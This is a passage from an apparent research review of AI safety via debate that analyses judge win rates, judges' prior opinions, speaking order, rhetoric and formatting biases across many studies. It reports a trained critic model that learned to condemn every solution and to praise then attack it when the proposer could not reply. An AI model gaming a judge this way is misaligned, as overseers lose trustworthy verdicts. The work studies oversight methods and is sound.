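Without fact checks, both judges read the same transcripts, so the gap between 1.9% and 18.6% is entirely due to the choice of judge. The gap is about 2.5 log-odds units, which is larger than the effect of debate in Khan's experiment with model judges.

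Both judges did worse with the fact checks than without them, although a few reliable facts should have helped. In about 60% of the cases where a check turned the 70B judge's correct verdict into a wrong one, the checker had answered "no" when the judge asked about a true or roughly true claim. For example, the judge asked whether one party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether anyone had disputed it, so the checker should have reported that the text didn't address the point. About 80% of the 8B judge's new mistakes came from confirming a true but irrelevant claim by the wrong side and then trusting that side's whole argument.

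With 20 checks, the 70B judge made no mistakes in 39 debates. That isn't enough to show that many checks are better than none, since a true error rate of up to about 7% could produce the same result.

A win rate of 98% for the correct side is very high for a judge that knew nothing about the worlds and had no verified quotations. This may be partly because the correct answers were more detailed. In a question about whether a blockade had strengthened one side's economy, the correct answer was 48 words long and included the year in which iron production overtook earlier bronze production and a 60% fall in the rival's toll revenue. The wrong answer was 29 words long and had no figures.

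The first answer was longer and more specific, which alone could have swayed a judge, but its details were also the evidence. In the sample debate on this question, the debater for the wrong answer accepted both facts and argued that they were misleading or temporary. A good judge should give weight to figures that an opponent who has read the same text cannot refute.

The published results don't separate these explanations, because they include no naive judge, who would see only the two answers. If such a judge picked the correct answer 90% of the time, the answers' wording would explain most of the 98%. If the judge did no better than chance, the debates would explain the result. Another test would be to rewrite the wrong answers to match the correct ones in length, using true but less relevant figures from the description.

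### When a critic helps a weak judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses newer models and difficult tasks, but its debaters choose their sides. A proposer writes a solution to a programming problem or an abstract grid puzzle. A critic reads it and decides whether to agree, and a weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. Since the proposer and critic may agree, there is no win rate for each side. The results are still relevant to the question of when a second debater gives the judge useful information.

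Adding a critic improved the judge's score by between 14.0 and 15.7 points on three of five pairings of debater and judge, compared with having a proposer defend its solution alone. One of these gains shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. On the other two pairings, the critic made no detectable difference. The score averages the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

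The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked the solution much less often than it did without a critic.

Where the critic helped, it mainly stopped the judge from approving incorrect solutions. The share of incorrect solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. Later replies again made no measurable difference, so a single independent objection provided nearly all the benefit.

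Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the three successful pairings also had the most capable models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also warns that its test doesn't apply directly to debates with assigned sides. An assigned opponent always objects, so the judge has to assess the objection itself, which probably makes the second condition even more important in self-play.

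### Two readings of the same average

The 76% average could arise because the correct side has a 76% chance of winning any debate on any question, or because it wins every debate on 76% of the questions and loses every debate on the other 24%. In the first case, the majority verdict of 25 debates on a question would be right more than 99% of the time. In the second, repeating the debates would not improve accuracy.

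There are many possibilities between these extremes. For example, the correct side might win 98% of debates on half the questions and 54% on the other half.

| Correct side's win rate | Questions where it loses two debates out of two | Majority correct after 25 debates |
|---|---|---|
| 76% on every question | 6% | 99.8% |
| 98% on half, 54% on half | 11% | 83% |
| 100% on 76% of questions, 0% on the rest | 24% | 76% |

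Telling these patterns apart doesn't require 25 debates per question. Let m be the correct side's average win rate and Var(s) the variance of its win rate between questions. If each question has two independent debates, the expected share of questions on which the correct side loses both is

(1 − m)² + Var(s)

With m = 0.76, the first term is 0.058, and anything above that comes from differences between questions. On 400 questions, an experimenter should see about 23 double losses if all questions are alike and about 96 if both debates on a question always have the same winner. Two debates per question would thus show how much the questions differ, although they couldn't reliably identify which individual records were misleading.

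The human trials of Khan and colleagues come close to this test. Each question received four to eight verdicts in each format, each from a different person reading a newly generated debate. When Khan's group combined the verdicts on a question, giving more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

If the correct side had an 88% chance of winning each verdict on every question, a majority of six verdicts, with ties broken at random, would be right 98.6% of the time. If the correct side always won on 88% of questions and always lost on the rest, combining verdicts would leave accuracy at 88%. The observed figures are much nearer to the first prediction. They correspond to about one or two wrong combined verdicts across the 47 questions.

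This is the best evidence here that repeated debates can correct mistakes, but it may overstate how well they do so in self-play with a model judge. Combining verdicts from different people cancels some of the judges' individual errors as well as the debaters'. Khan's group do not establish which mattered more. A single model judge might make the same mistake in every debate.

Their results with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge are less encouraging. Taking the majority of several verdicts on the same transcript reduced errors by 19%, or about 4 percentage points, and three votes were as good as any larger number. If the errors had been independent, adding more votes would have eliminated almost all of them, so most of the judge's mistakes were evidently stable for a given transcript. However, they didn't repeat the debates, and a stable mistake could reflect either one badly argued debate or a question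 on which the correct side would nearly always lose.

The causes of the mistakes suggest that some would recur if the same question were debated again, while others might not. Of the debates that Khan's human judges got wrong, 26% involved a correct answer that was difficult to support with quotations, and 14% involved one that readers had to infer from the story. Those difficulties come from the question, so they would recur in every debate about it. Poor choice of quotations was more common, and another debate might correct it unless the model overlooks the same passage every time.

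Kenton and colleagues found similar differences in 24 closed-task debates that their strongest judge decided wrongly, 12 from TruthfulQA and 12 on logic problems. In six of the TruthfulQA debates, the question was ambiguous and the wrong side won by choosing a reading that suited its answer, a tactic that should work again. In eleven of the logic debates, the judge's own reasoning failed. The losing debater had often pointed out the real flaw, but the judge didn't use it.

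Kenton's group also divided their debates by whether the debater model, answering alone, would have chosen the correct answer. The model chose correctly on 88% of hidden-text questions, 84% of closed questions and 71% of questions with images. The judge was less accurate on the questions the model got wrong, so the correct side won less often where a user would most want the debate to correct the model. Those questions may also be harder for the judge, so the model's own error isn't necessarily the cause.

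The experiment with invented worlds has three debates on each question, enough to estimate how much verdicts vary between debates on the same question. Its 70B judge made only 6 mistakes in 318 debates without fact checks, so the wrong side won a majority on at most 3 of the 106 questions. The 8B judge made 59 mistakes. These could be concentrated on as few as 20 questions, with the judge wrong in all three debates on nearly every one, or spread over 59 questions with one mistake each. If they were spread over 59 questions, taking the majority of three debates would have corrected every one. The published totals fit both possibilities, but the transcripts and individual verdicts are public, so the mistakes on each question could be counted.

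## The judge's prior opinion

A judge that makes the same mistake in every debate on a question may have held the wrong opinion before reading any of them. Suppose Eve's employer shows a judge model only the question and the two answers, and the model picks "yes" 90% of the time, perhaps because an interview seems to have little downside. If the debates don't affect the model's choice, "yes" will still win about 90% of them, and that win rate will contain no information about Eve.

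When a judge votes on its prior opinion, running more debates makes the win rate look like stronger evidence for the winning side's answer than it is. With 18 wins in 20 debates, the 95% confidence interval for the side's win rate runs from about 70% to 97%. With 900 wins in 1,000, it runs from 88% to 92%. The second estimate is more precise, but it only measures how often this judge votes for that side, which the judge would have done without hearing the debates.

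Faulty judges can give repeatable results. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had models compare pairs of answers in both orders. In a sample of pairs, one small Qwen model gave conflicting verdicts 44% of the time. Yet over ten runs of the full test, the standard deviation of its average inconsistency was only about 0.0015, on a scale from 0 to 1. The study did not test debates, but a judge's prior opinion could be just as stable.

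Even a weak prior can produce a high win rate. Suppose a judge starts each debate 60% confident in "yes", which is 0.4 in log-odds, and ends by picking whichever answer it finds more likely. If each debate shifts its log-odds by a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3, "yes" wins about 91% of the debates.

### Measuring the shift from a naive judge

To find out what the debates contribute, an experimenter can compare the side win rate with the verdicts of a naive judge. If the naive judge picks an answer at rate n and the answer wins debates at rate s, the shift is

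shift = ln(s / (1 − s)) − ln(n / (1 − n))

Suppose "yes" wins 75% of the debates about Eve, and the naive judge also picks "yes" 75% of the time. Both rates have log-odds of 1.10, so the shift is zero. For another candidate, "yes" wins 55% of the debates, but the naive judge picks it 20% of the time. The debates helped this candidate and not Eve, because the log-odds rose from −1.39 to 0.20. That shift of 1.59 would take a judge with no prior leaning from 50% to 83%.

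Both rates are estimates, so the shift is less certain than either. With 100 naive verdicts and 100 debates, the margin of error on each of these shifts is about 0.6. With 20 of each, the margin on the shift of 1.59 is 1.4. Naive verdicts are much easier to collect than debates, so there is little reason to collect only a few.

A judge model run at temperature 0, the least random setting, tends to give the same naive answer to a question every time. Its naive rate on that question is then 0% or 100%, and the log-odds are infinite. Carro and colleagues ran their commercial judges at this setting. The experimenter can instead ask the judge for its probability before and after the debate.

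Comparing a probability with a win rate doesn't work. The judge who started out 60% confident would appear to move from 0.4 to 2.3 in log-odds, a large shift towards "yes", although the debates favoured neither side. Comparing how often the judge picks "yes" with and without a debate has a milder problem. That judge would always pick "yes" without a debate and 91% of the time with one, which looks like a shift towards "no". Debates that only add noise pull a lopsided rate back towards 50%, so a small shift against the judge's prior is weak evidence.

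### Judges with mainstream and sceptical beliefs

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on a subject where people already had firm opinions. They surveyed 650 US residents about COVID-19 and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks were ineffective. The judges assessed claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones, from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles.

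Two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, debated over three rounds, one arguing that a claim was true and the other that it was false. They could cite web pages, including misinformation that backed the false version. Each judge could question the debaters but couldn't open the sources, and gave a verdict before and after the debate.

| Judges | Debates | Correct before | Correct after | Shift in log-odds |
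|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 232 | 64.2% | 71.1% | 0.32 |
| Sceptical | 216 | 62.0% | 69.0% | 0.31 |
| All | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% | 0.31 |

Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven percentage points. The paper's abstract instead compares debate with consultancy, in which judges hear a single consultant, and reports that accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate for mainstream judges and 4.7 points higher for sceptics. About half of the 15.2 points arose because consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy from 63.4% to about 56%. The sceptics' 4.7 points could be due to chance (p = 0.2).

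The final accuracy of 70.1% corresponds to log-odds of 0.85, of which 0.54 was present before the debates. Nearly two thirds of the correct side's lead therefore came from the judges' prior opinions. The judge's verdict didn't change in about three out of four sessions.

Judges with strong opinions were harder to correct. Among judges who began with the wrong answer, 62% switched to the right one if their initial confidence was below 40 on a 100-point scale, but only 33% did if it was above 70. With judges this confident in the wrong answer, it would win about two debates out of three, and running more debates would only make its lead look more secure.

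However, the experiment is a limited test of strong priors. The sceptics started out almost as accurate as the mainstream judges, so their general beliefs about the pandemic can't have misled them much about these claims. Rahman and colleagues also selected the debate judges, choosing 51 of the 68 participants for their thoughtful work in earlier consultancy sessions. Less careful judges might have gained less from debate.

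Rahman's group then gave GPT-4o judges personas built from the human judges' backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs. After debates, these judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew their personas and 77.3% when they didn't. GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time. But it isn't clear that the personas reproduced anyone's prior. After debates, the persona judges agreed with their human counterparts on 66.1% of verdicts, slightly less than the 67.9% for GPT-4o without a persona. Two judges as accurate as the human and persona judges would agree about 61% of the time even if their errors were unrelated.

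Another test used only model judges, with 146 true and 37 false claims about climate. GPT-4o and a smaller Qwen model lost a lot of accuracy when a lone consultant argued for the wrong answer, and their accuracy was steadier when they read debates. But a judge that always answered "true" would be correct on about 80% of these claims, so accuracy on them means little unless it is compared with that baseline.

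### Beliefs and votes in online debates

Political beliefs can predict a verdict much better than the COVID-19 beliefs did. Durmus and Cardie (2018), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, studied written debates between people on debate.org, where readers awarded points to each side. For political debates between a conservative and a liberal, they tried to predict which debater each conservative or liberal reader would score higher.

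Knowing only which debater shared the reader's ideology was enough to predict who the reader thought had done better with 80.4% accuracy. Features of the language, such as politeness, rhetorical questions and signs of cited evidence, gave 59.6% accuracy, and always guessing the more common winner gave 50.9%. Using both ideology and language raised accuracy only to 81.8%. No method using only the text could have exceeded 75.4%, because readers of the same debate often disagreed about who had done better.

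These figures probably overstate how much a prior would matter in self-play. Readers could see the debaters' profiles, so some may have favored a debater who shared their politics rather than an argument they agreed with, and copies of a model have no such profiles. Counts of words and phrases are also a crude measure of how good an argument is. For religious debates, Durmus and Cardie looked only at readers who had changed their minds, and among them a shared religion predicted the more convincing debater as well as the debaters' language did, with 65.4% accuracy.

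*A Corpus for Modeling User and Language Effects in Argumentation* (Durmus and Cardie, 2019) looks at who won each debate overall. Information about the debaters and voters predicted the winner 68.4% of the time, compared with 60.3% for language. But the information about debaters included their experience and past success. On its own, the similarity between debaters and audience predicted the winner 62.5% of the time, only slightly more often than language did.

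### When the prior changes how a judge weighs arguments

Subtracting the naive log-odds assumes that the prior and the arguments add up, as they do in Kovařík and Carey's model when the pieces of evidence are independent. Real judges may give more weight to arguments they already agree with. Suppose the arguments for "yes" and "no" are each worth 2 units of log-odds, but a judge counts arguments against its own opinion at half strength. A judge that starts at 1 in favour of "yes" ends at 1 + 2 − 1 = 2. One that starts at −1 ends at −1 + 1 − 2 = −2. Each has moved one unit further in the direction it already leaned, although the arguments were equally strong. Subtracting the prior would leave that unit, which would look like evidence from the debate.

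Carro's group found this kind of movement in some judges but not in others. Their debates covered ten scientific and technological topics. They grouped human judges by their existing general beliefs and gave model judges an accurate or a mistaken belief in their instructions. Someone who believes that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft, for example, will more readily accept that the United States only funded research into supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s than that it banned such flights.

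| Judge | General belief | Correct before | Correct after | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Accurate | 61.7% | 70.2% | 0.4 |
| People | Mistaken | 20.0% | 44.4% | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Accurate | 91.4% | 93.4% | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Mistaken | 13.1% | 8.1% | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | Mistaken | 16.7% | 5.6% | −1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mistaken | 3.5% | 20.2% | 1.9 |

Judges with mistaken beliefs show why it is useful to correct for prior opinion. They still chose the wrong answer in more than half of the debates, so their verdicts alone would favor the wrong answer, but they shifted toward the right one after debate. This group had only 45 people, and its change alone wasn't statistically significant. Judges with mistaken beliefs didn't improve after consultancy, going from 37.5% to 34.4% correct, which suggests that the improvement with debate didn't come only from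 judges reconsidering their answers.

Claude Sonnet 4 moved towards whichever belief it had been given. Accuracy across both groups of Claude judges hardly changed, from 52.3% to 50.8%, because the groups moved in opposite directions. The changes are small, about ten verdicts out of 200 for the mistaken judges, but they recurred in every panel of judges that Carro's group tested. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both starting with mistaken beliefs, shifted in opposite directions after reading debates on the same questions. A single judge's shift may therefore reflect the judge as much as the arguments.

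Part of this may be role-play. The model judges had instructions to answer from the assigned perspective, but also to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model may follow one instruction more closely than the other, and a belief it acquired in training might not change in the same way as an assigned one.

One check is to show the same transcripts to judges with opposite priors. In the example with equal arguments, their shifts were 1 and −1, which cancel. If the arguments for "yes" were worth 3 and those for "no" worth 1, the judge leaning towards "yes" would shift 2.5 towards "yes" and the other would shift 0.5 the same way. When both judges move in the same direction, biased weighting can't be the whole explanation. Claude's two shifts nearly cancel, so its verdicts provide almost no evidence for the correct answers, even though it was 93% accurate when its prior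 belief was accurate.

### When the prior rests on good evidence

A prior can also be right for good reasons, and subtracting it then loses information. When assigned no belief, the five commercial models that Carro and colleagues used as judges picked the correct answer between 85% and 93% of the time before reading a debate. Their training data probably included many of the facts.

Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy above that of its naive verdicts, from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance (p = 0.068). The clearest loss was in Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, whose accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, a shift of about one unit of log-odds away from the correct answers. Anyone who trusted that shift and ignored Gemma's naive verdicts would have discarded the better evidence.

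The shift in the judge's opinion also leaves out evidence that the judge already had. One of the questions was about the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment that produced a record 59 megajoules of energy. If a judge model learned this figure in training, its prior already reflects it, so the shift would be close to zero when a debater cites it, even though the evidence is overwhelming.

If "yes" wins 75% of the debates and the judge's prior for "yes" was also 75%, the debates gave this judge no further reason to choose "yes", though "yes" may still have support. Anyone who has already asked the judge model for its opinion should subtract the prior from the win rate to avoid counting the same opinion twice. Anyone who hasn't may want to keep the prior and weight it according to how often the judge is right about comparable questions without a debate.

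In Eve's case, subtracting the judge's prior opinion would lose little information. The naive judge has never seen her résumé, so its preference for "yes" can only reflect how often interviews are worthwhile in general, or a tendency to agree. Whether to subtract is harder to decide for moral dilemmas. A judge model may be very consistent on them, but there is no answer key to distinguish an informed prior from a bias.

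### Errors that judges and debaters share

Using several judges helps correct for one judge's prior only if the judges make different mistakes. Language models are trained on overlapping text, so a judge model may have learned the same errors as the debaters and other judge models.

Suppose most web pages repeat an outdated account of some discovery. The naive judge favours that account, and the debater defending it has plenty of familiar material. The debater for the correct answer may not know about the finding that overturned the old account. The judge could then shift even further towards the wrong answer. Subtracting the naive rate would remove the judge's initial error, but the debate would still lack the argument that neither debater knew.

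Agreement among judges is hard to interpret for the same reason. Suppose each of five judges is right 80% of the time on questions with two possible answers. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time, and a unanimous verdict is about a thousand times more likely to be right than wrong. If they all make exactly the same errors, every verdict is unanimous, but one in five is still wrong.

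Carro's group found that when most members of a panel of Claude Sonnet 4 copies shared a mistaken belief, a majority vote preserved the mistake. With seven judges, 56.3% of votes were correct, compared with 53.8% with three, which was not a significant difference. The result confirms that voting can't remove an error that most of the voters share. It doesn't measure how often separately trained models share an error, because the experimenters planted the beliefs and fixed the size of each majority.

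Panels of seven judges drawn from several models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% after discussing the debate among themselves, while panels of seven Claude judges fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the variety of models may not explain the difference.

People's errors are probably less alike than those of several copies of one model. When Carro's group combined the verdicts of three people who had read the same debate, the majority was right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before the debate. But if both debaters had missed a fact that the panel didn't know either, the panel couldn't have noticed.

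## Speaking order, role and presentation

A judge with no prior opinion about Eve may still favour one debater because of when it speaks or how it writes. Some of these advantages come from a debater's assigned place in the debate. The last speaker, for instance, can make a claim that the opponent has no turn left to refute. Suppose "yes" wins 80% of debates when it speaks last and 60% when it speaks first. Running half the debates in each order gives "yes" a win rate of 70%, with both answers speaking last equally often.

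Other advantages come with the answer being defended, whichever seat the debater has. Suppose Eve once repaired a hospital's computer system overnight during a storm. The story is memorable, and the debater for "yes" can tell it from either seat. "Yes" may also gain because the judge tends to agree with proposals, because the employer normally interviews everyone, or because "no" has more to prove. Swapping the speaking order doesn't remove any of these advantages. It doesn't remove the advantage of real support either, so a lead that survives the swap could come from better evidence or from a better story.

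When both debaters write at the same time, the experimenter can swap the order by showing the judge the same speeches in reverse. When they take turns, the second speaker has already read the first speech, so the experimenter has to run new debates. Carro and colleagues chose simultaneous speeches because judges in their earlier work on subjective questions had favoured the second speaker.

Averaging over both speaking orders fully removes the effect of order only if going first helps both answers equally. If the storm story gains more from going first than the other answer does, the average will still include part of that extra gain.

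### Rhetoric in detective debates

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how far rhetoric can move human judges. They used four short detective stories with known solutions. One debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had found most suspicious. The judges read only the debate, in which each side described the events, argued its case, and then replied to the other side.

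Each story had one plain debate and 16 manipulated ones, 68 debates in all. In the manipulated debates, one side did one of four things in its arguments and rebuttal:

- It kept returning to the facts it had presented at the start (anchoring).
- It relied on a logical fallacy.
- It used technical-sounding jargon.
- It wrote at greater length.

The culprit's accuser used the rhetoric in half of these debates, and the innocent suspect's accuser used it in the other half. In total, 369 people each judged one debate.

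Judges chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when the first speaker used the rhetoric and 49.7% when the second speaker did. The average shift towards the side using the rhetoric was therefore 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), half the difference between those rates. A shift of this size would turn an even contest into about 59 to 41. In log-odds it is 0.37, slightly more than the 0.31 by which debates moved Rahman's judges towards the right answer.

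The estimated effects of the individual manipulations were 7.1 points for fallacies, 7.2 for jargon, 9.2 for anchoring and 11.1 for length. None was statistically significant on its own, since only about 75 judges saw each one, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so their effect may not come from length alone.

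The 8.6 points probably overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because Liu's group screened the manipulated debates for their effect on judges. They showed each debate to six model judges and kept it only if at least one moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise, they generated a new version. Learning to win by trial and error would involve a similar selection, so the estimate may be more realistic for trained debaters than for untrained ones.

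Judges chose the first speaker in 70.8% of the plain debates, more often than when the first speaker used the rhetoric. Compared with the plain debates, the rhetoric helped only the second speaker. The plain debates had only 72 judges, so this could be due to chance.

Only 30% of judges correctly identified which side was using the rhetoric. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Recognising the rhetoric may have protected them from it, but Liu's group asked about bias only after the verdict, and people may call a side biased because they have already rejected it. Nearly half of the judges of plain debates also reported some bias.

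In self-play, rhetoric affects the win rate only if the two copies of the model use it unequally. For example, a model might use jargon whenever it defends the answer with less evidence. The jargon would then help that answer in every debate, whichever side spoke first.

### Speaking order or easier stories

In the plain debates, judges were right 75% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 32% when that debater spoke second. This gap of about 43 points is two and a half times the 17-point gap that the rhetoric produced. Judges were right in only 51% of the plain debates overall, so if the gap comes from speaking order, order affected their verdicts far more than the truth did.

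However, Liu's group fixed the order within each story. The debater accusing the real culprit always spoke first in "Our Quarterback Is Missing" and "The Diamond Necklace", and always second in "The Missing Briefcase" and "The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy". The comparison of 75% with 32% therefore also compares two stories with two others. Liu and colleagues write that their balanced design, which puts the truth first in half of the stories, lets them estimate the effect of position without confounding, but four stories are too few to separate the effect of order from the strength of the case against each culprit.

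The stories certainly differed. Among the 242 judges whose written explanations Liu's group analysed, accuracy was:

| Story | Culprit's accuser | Judges who were right |
|---|---|---|
| Our Quarterback Is Missing | First | 72% |
| The Diamond Necklace | First | 66% |
| The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy | Second | 51% |
| The Missing Briefcase | Second | 29% |

Accuracy on the last two stories differs by 22 points, even though they had the same speaking order. That difference is as large as the gap between the two orders when the manipulated debates are included (63% against 41%). If order had no effect and some stories were easier than others, there would be a one-in-six chance that the two easiest both had the truth first. The published p-value (below 0.001) depends on counting each judge as independent evidence, although all the judges of a story read about the same case in the same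 order.

The stories with the truth first might have been easier partly because they offered more physical evidence. In "The Diamond Necklace", the thief's pointed heels had left marks in the carpet. Of the 34 judges who relied mainly on physical evidence in that story, 29 were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. Judges of the two stories with the truth second cited physical evidence only three times in total, probably because those stories offered less of it.

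The same story has a good example of an advantage that comes from the answer itself. The innocent suspect, a retired colonel, wore a baggy suit with large pockets, and many judges inferred that he could have hidden the necklace in them. Only two of the 13 judges who decided mainly on opportunity were right. The pockets would have looked just as suspicious if the colonel's accuser had spoken first.

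The six model judges did better when the truth came second. On the plain debates, they were right in 8 of 12 verdicts when it came second and in 5 of 12 when it came first. If the two stories in which the truth came first were easier for everyone, the models should have done better on them. It is therefore still plausible that speaking first helps with human judges, though 24 verdicts are few and models may not find the same stories difficult as people do.

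Liu's group could test the effect of speaking order by showing new judges much the same speeches in the opposite order. This is possible because the debaters followed fixed plans, and their rebuttals answered a set summary of the opposing case, not the opponent's actual words. If accuracy on "The Missing Briefcase" rose from around 30% to around 70%, speaking order would be the likely cause.

Experiments in which several models discuss a question have also found effects of speaking order. In *When Order Matters* (2026), one strong model and two weaker ones spoke in turn, and the majority decided the answer. When the strong model spoke first rather than last, it had more influence and the group was more accurate. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports that agents' attitudes leaned towards whichever party's agent spoke first, but that this effect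 had mostly disappeared by the closing remarks. Both experiments let the participants change their minds and had no separate judge, so they are only indirect evidence about self-play with assigned answers. Since some judges have favoured the second speaker, it seems unsafe to assume which position is better.

### A critic with the last word

A debater's role can also give it an advantage. In a 2026 experiment, researchers used reinforcement learning to train two copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to debate competition mathematics. One copy, the proposer, wrote a solution. The other, the critic, commented on it. The proposer then replied, and the critic spoke last. A judge model that received no training decided whether the solution was valid.

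When the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, its verdicts became far less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emphatic language, whether or not it contained an error. It also learned to call the solution correct in its first speech and attack it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. When the judge was the Qwen model itself, it also rejected more correct solutions during training, but the increase was slower and smaller.

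Suppose the critic wins 90 out of 100 debates about one solution. Before training, that record might be good evidence that the solution contains an error. After training, the critic might win nearly as often against a correct solution, and the record would mostly reflect its role and the fact that it speaks last. The researchers blame both, because the critic gained only from rejections and had no incentive to be honest. They suggest having both sides write their final statements at the same time, or penalising the critic when the proposer can show that a criticism is spurious.

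The published curves come from a single random seed, so it isn't clear how often training would produce the same pattern. The proposer's solutions kept improving even as the judge got worse at assessing them. Debate training may therefore produce better answers while making the win rates less informative.

Giving the proposer the last word would remove one of the critic's advantages, but it would not correct this record, because the proposer would still be the only one defending the solution. On a yes-or-no question, the experimenter can instead assign each answer to both roles, so that the proposer recommends interviewing Eve in one set of debates and turning her down in another.

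Suppose the judge accepts a recommendation to interview 30% of the time and a recommendation against it 10% of the time. The critic wins most debates in both sets. But the case for an interview wins 30% of the time as a proposal and 90% as a criticism, an average of 60%, so it wins more often overall when each side plays both roles equally often. This comparison works less well for two solutions to a mathematics problem, because both may be wrong.

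Some of the critic's advantage comes from the claim under debate rather than the format. A proof is correct only if every step is right, so the critic needs to find only one real mistake. This helps the judge reach the right verdict when the solution is wrong, but it becomes a problem when the judge accepts a confident accusation that doesn't identify a real mistake.

### Formatting, length and position in model judges

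Self-play should remove many differences in style, but those that remain may still matter, because some model judges react strongly to formatting.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judge models on pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in Markdown, a simple code for headings, bold type and lists. In other pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long. A fair judge would usually declare a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the Markdown or longer answer minus the share for the plain or shorter one, so 0 means no preference and 1 means the judge always chose Markdown or the longer answer.

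*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judge models, including the same five, on pairs of chatbot answers shown in both orders. The first column of figures below comes from that study and the other two from Soumik's.

| Judge model | Verdicts for the favoured position | Preference for Markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.2% | +0.76 | +0.40 |
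| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.5% | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.8% | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.7% | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | +0.10 | −0.04 |

If Gemini 2.5 Pro never declared a tie, a score of 0.76 would mean that it chose Markdown 88% of the time. That preference is 2 units of log-odds, more than debates added for the correct side with Khan's model judge. Even if Markdown is easier to read, that probably doesn't explain such a strong preference, since two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five models chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

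Showing the answers in both orders changed the preference for Markdown by at most 0.06, as expected, since the formatting moves with the answer. Asking the judge to reason step by step helped more, lowering Claude Sonnet 4's score from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. In a debate, it would be simpler to remove the formatting before the judge reads the speeches. Otherwise, the debater for "yes" might present Eve's projects as a list while the debater for "no" explains in paragraphs what is missing from her file, and "yes" would gain from the list in every debate.

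Position affects most of these judges less than formatting does, but some newer models still favour one position. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 50.4% of its verdicts to its favoured position, and GPT-5.4 gave 58.3%. The small Qwen 3 8B was the most biased judge that Norman and colleagues tested, at 69.2%. Its verdicts and those of Gemini 2.5 Flash were also among the most repeatable.

The two studies differ on length. Norman's group found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges, including the Gemini and Llama models that clearly preferred Soumik's padded answers. Ordinary chatbot answers differ in quality as well as length, which may hide a preference for longer answers that appears when the content is the same. The studies also differ on position. Soumik found almost no bias in any of the five models, but he tested it with two identical answers, which a judge can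 easily call a tie. Gemini 2.5 Flash may favour a position only when it has to choose between two different answers.

The best test of a debate judge's biases would therefore use debates. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) had four models from 2024 rank the arguments in debates by how well they withstood attacks. With simple instructions, the models' rankings of arguments from an online debate encyclopedia correlated at only 0.11 with rankings computed from a map of which arguments supported or attacked which. Worked examples with step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation to 0.46, partly by reducing the influence of length and position. Current models may do better.

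### Rewording and negating the question

An experimenter can check whether the judge favours the word "yes" by debating the negation, "Should we turn Eve down without an interview?" The debater who wants an interview then argues "no". Suppose this side wins 80% of debates on the original question and 60% on the negated one. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41. Their average, 0.90, corresponds to a win rate of 71%. Half the difference, 0.49, is the advantage the original wording gave the case for an interview.

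That advantage may have several causes. The judge may be biased towards agreeing, expect whoever proposes something to prove their case, or treat rejection as unkind. Other wordings of the question can help to separate these causes. "Should Eve go through to the next round?" keeps "yes" as the answer in favour of an interview but changes the tone, and labelling the answers "interview" and "no interview" avoids "yes" and "no".

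The negated question has to describe exactly the same choice as the original. If the two questions were "Should we hire Eve?" and "Should we reject Eve?", a judge who thought she should go on a waiting list could consistently answer "no" to both. Similarly, the negation of "All of Eve's references are good" is "At least one of Eve's references isn't good", not "All of her references are bad", because her references could be mixed. The debater for the negation needs only one weak reference, and rewording the question can't make the two debaters' tasks equally hard.

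Rewording can't reveal advantages that come from the content. The storm story will be just as memorable when the question is negated, and a judge that thinks most candidates deserve an interview will go on thinking so. If the case for an interview wins 90% of debates under every wording, the wording probably isn't responsible, but the judge may still be wrong about Eve.

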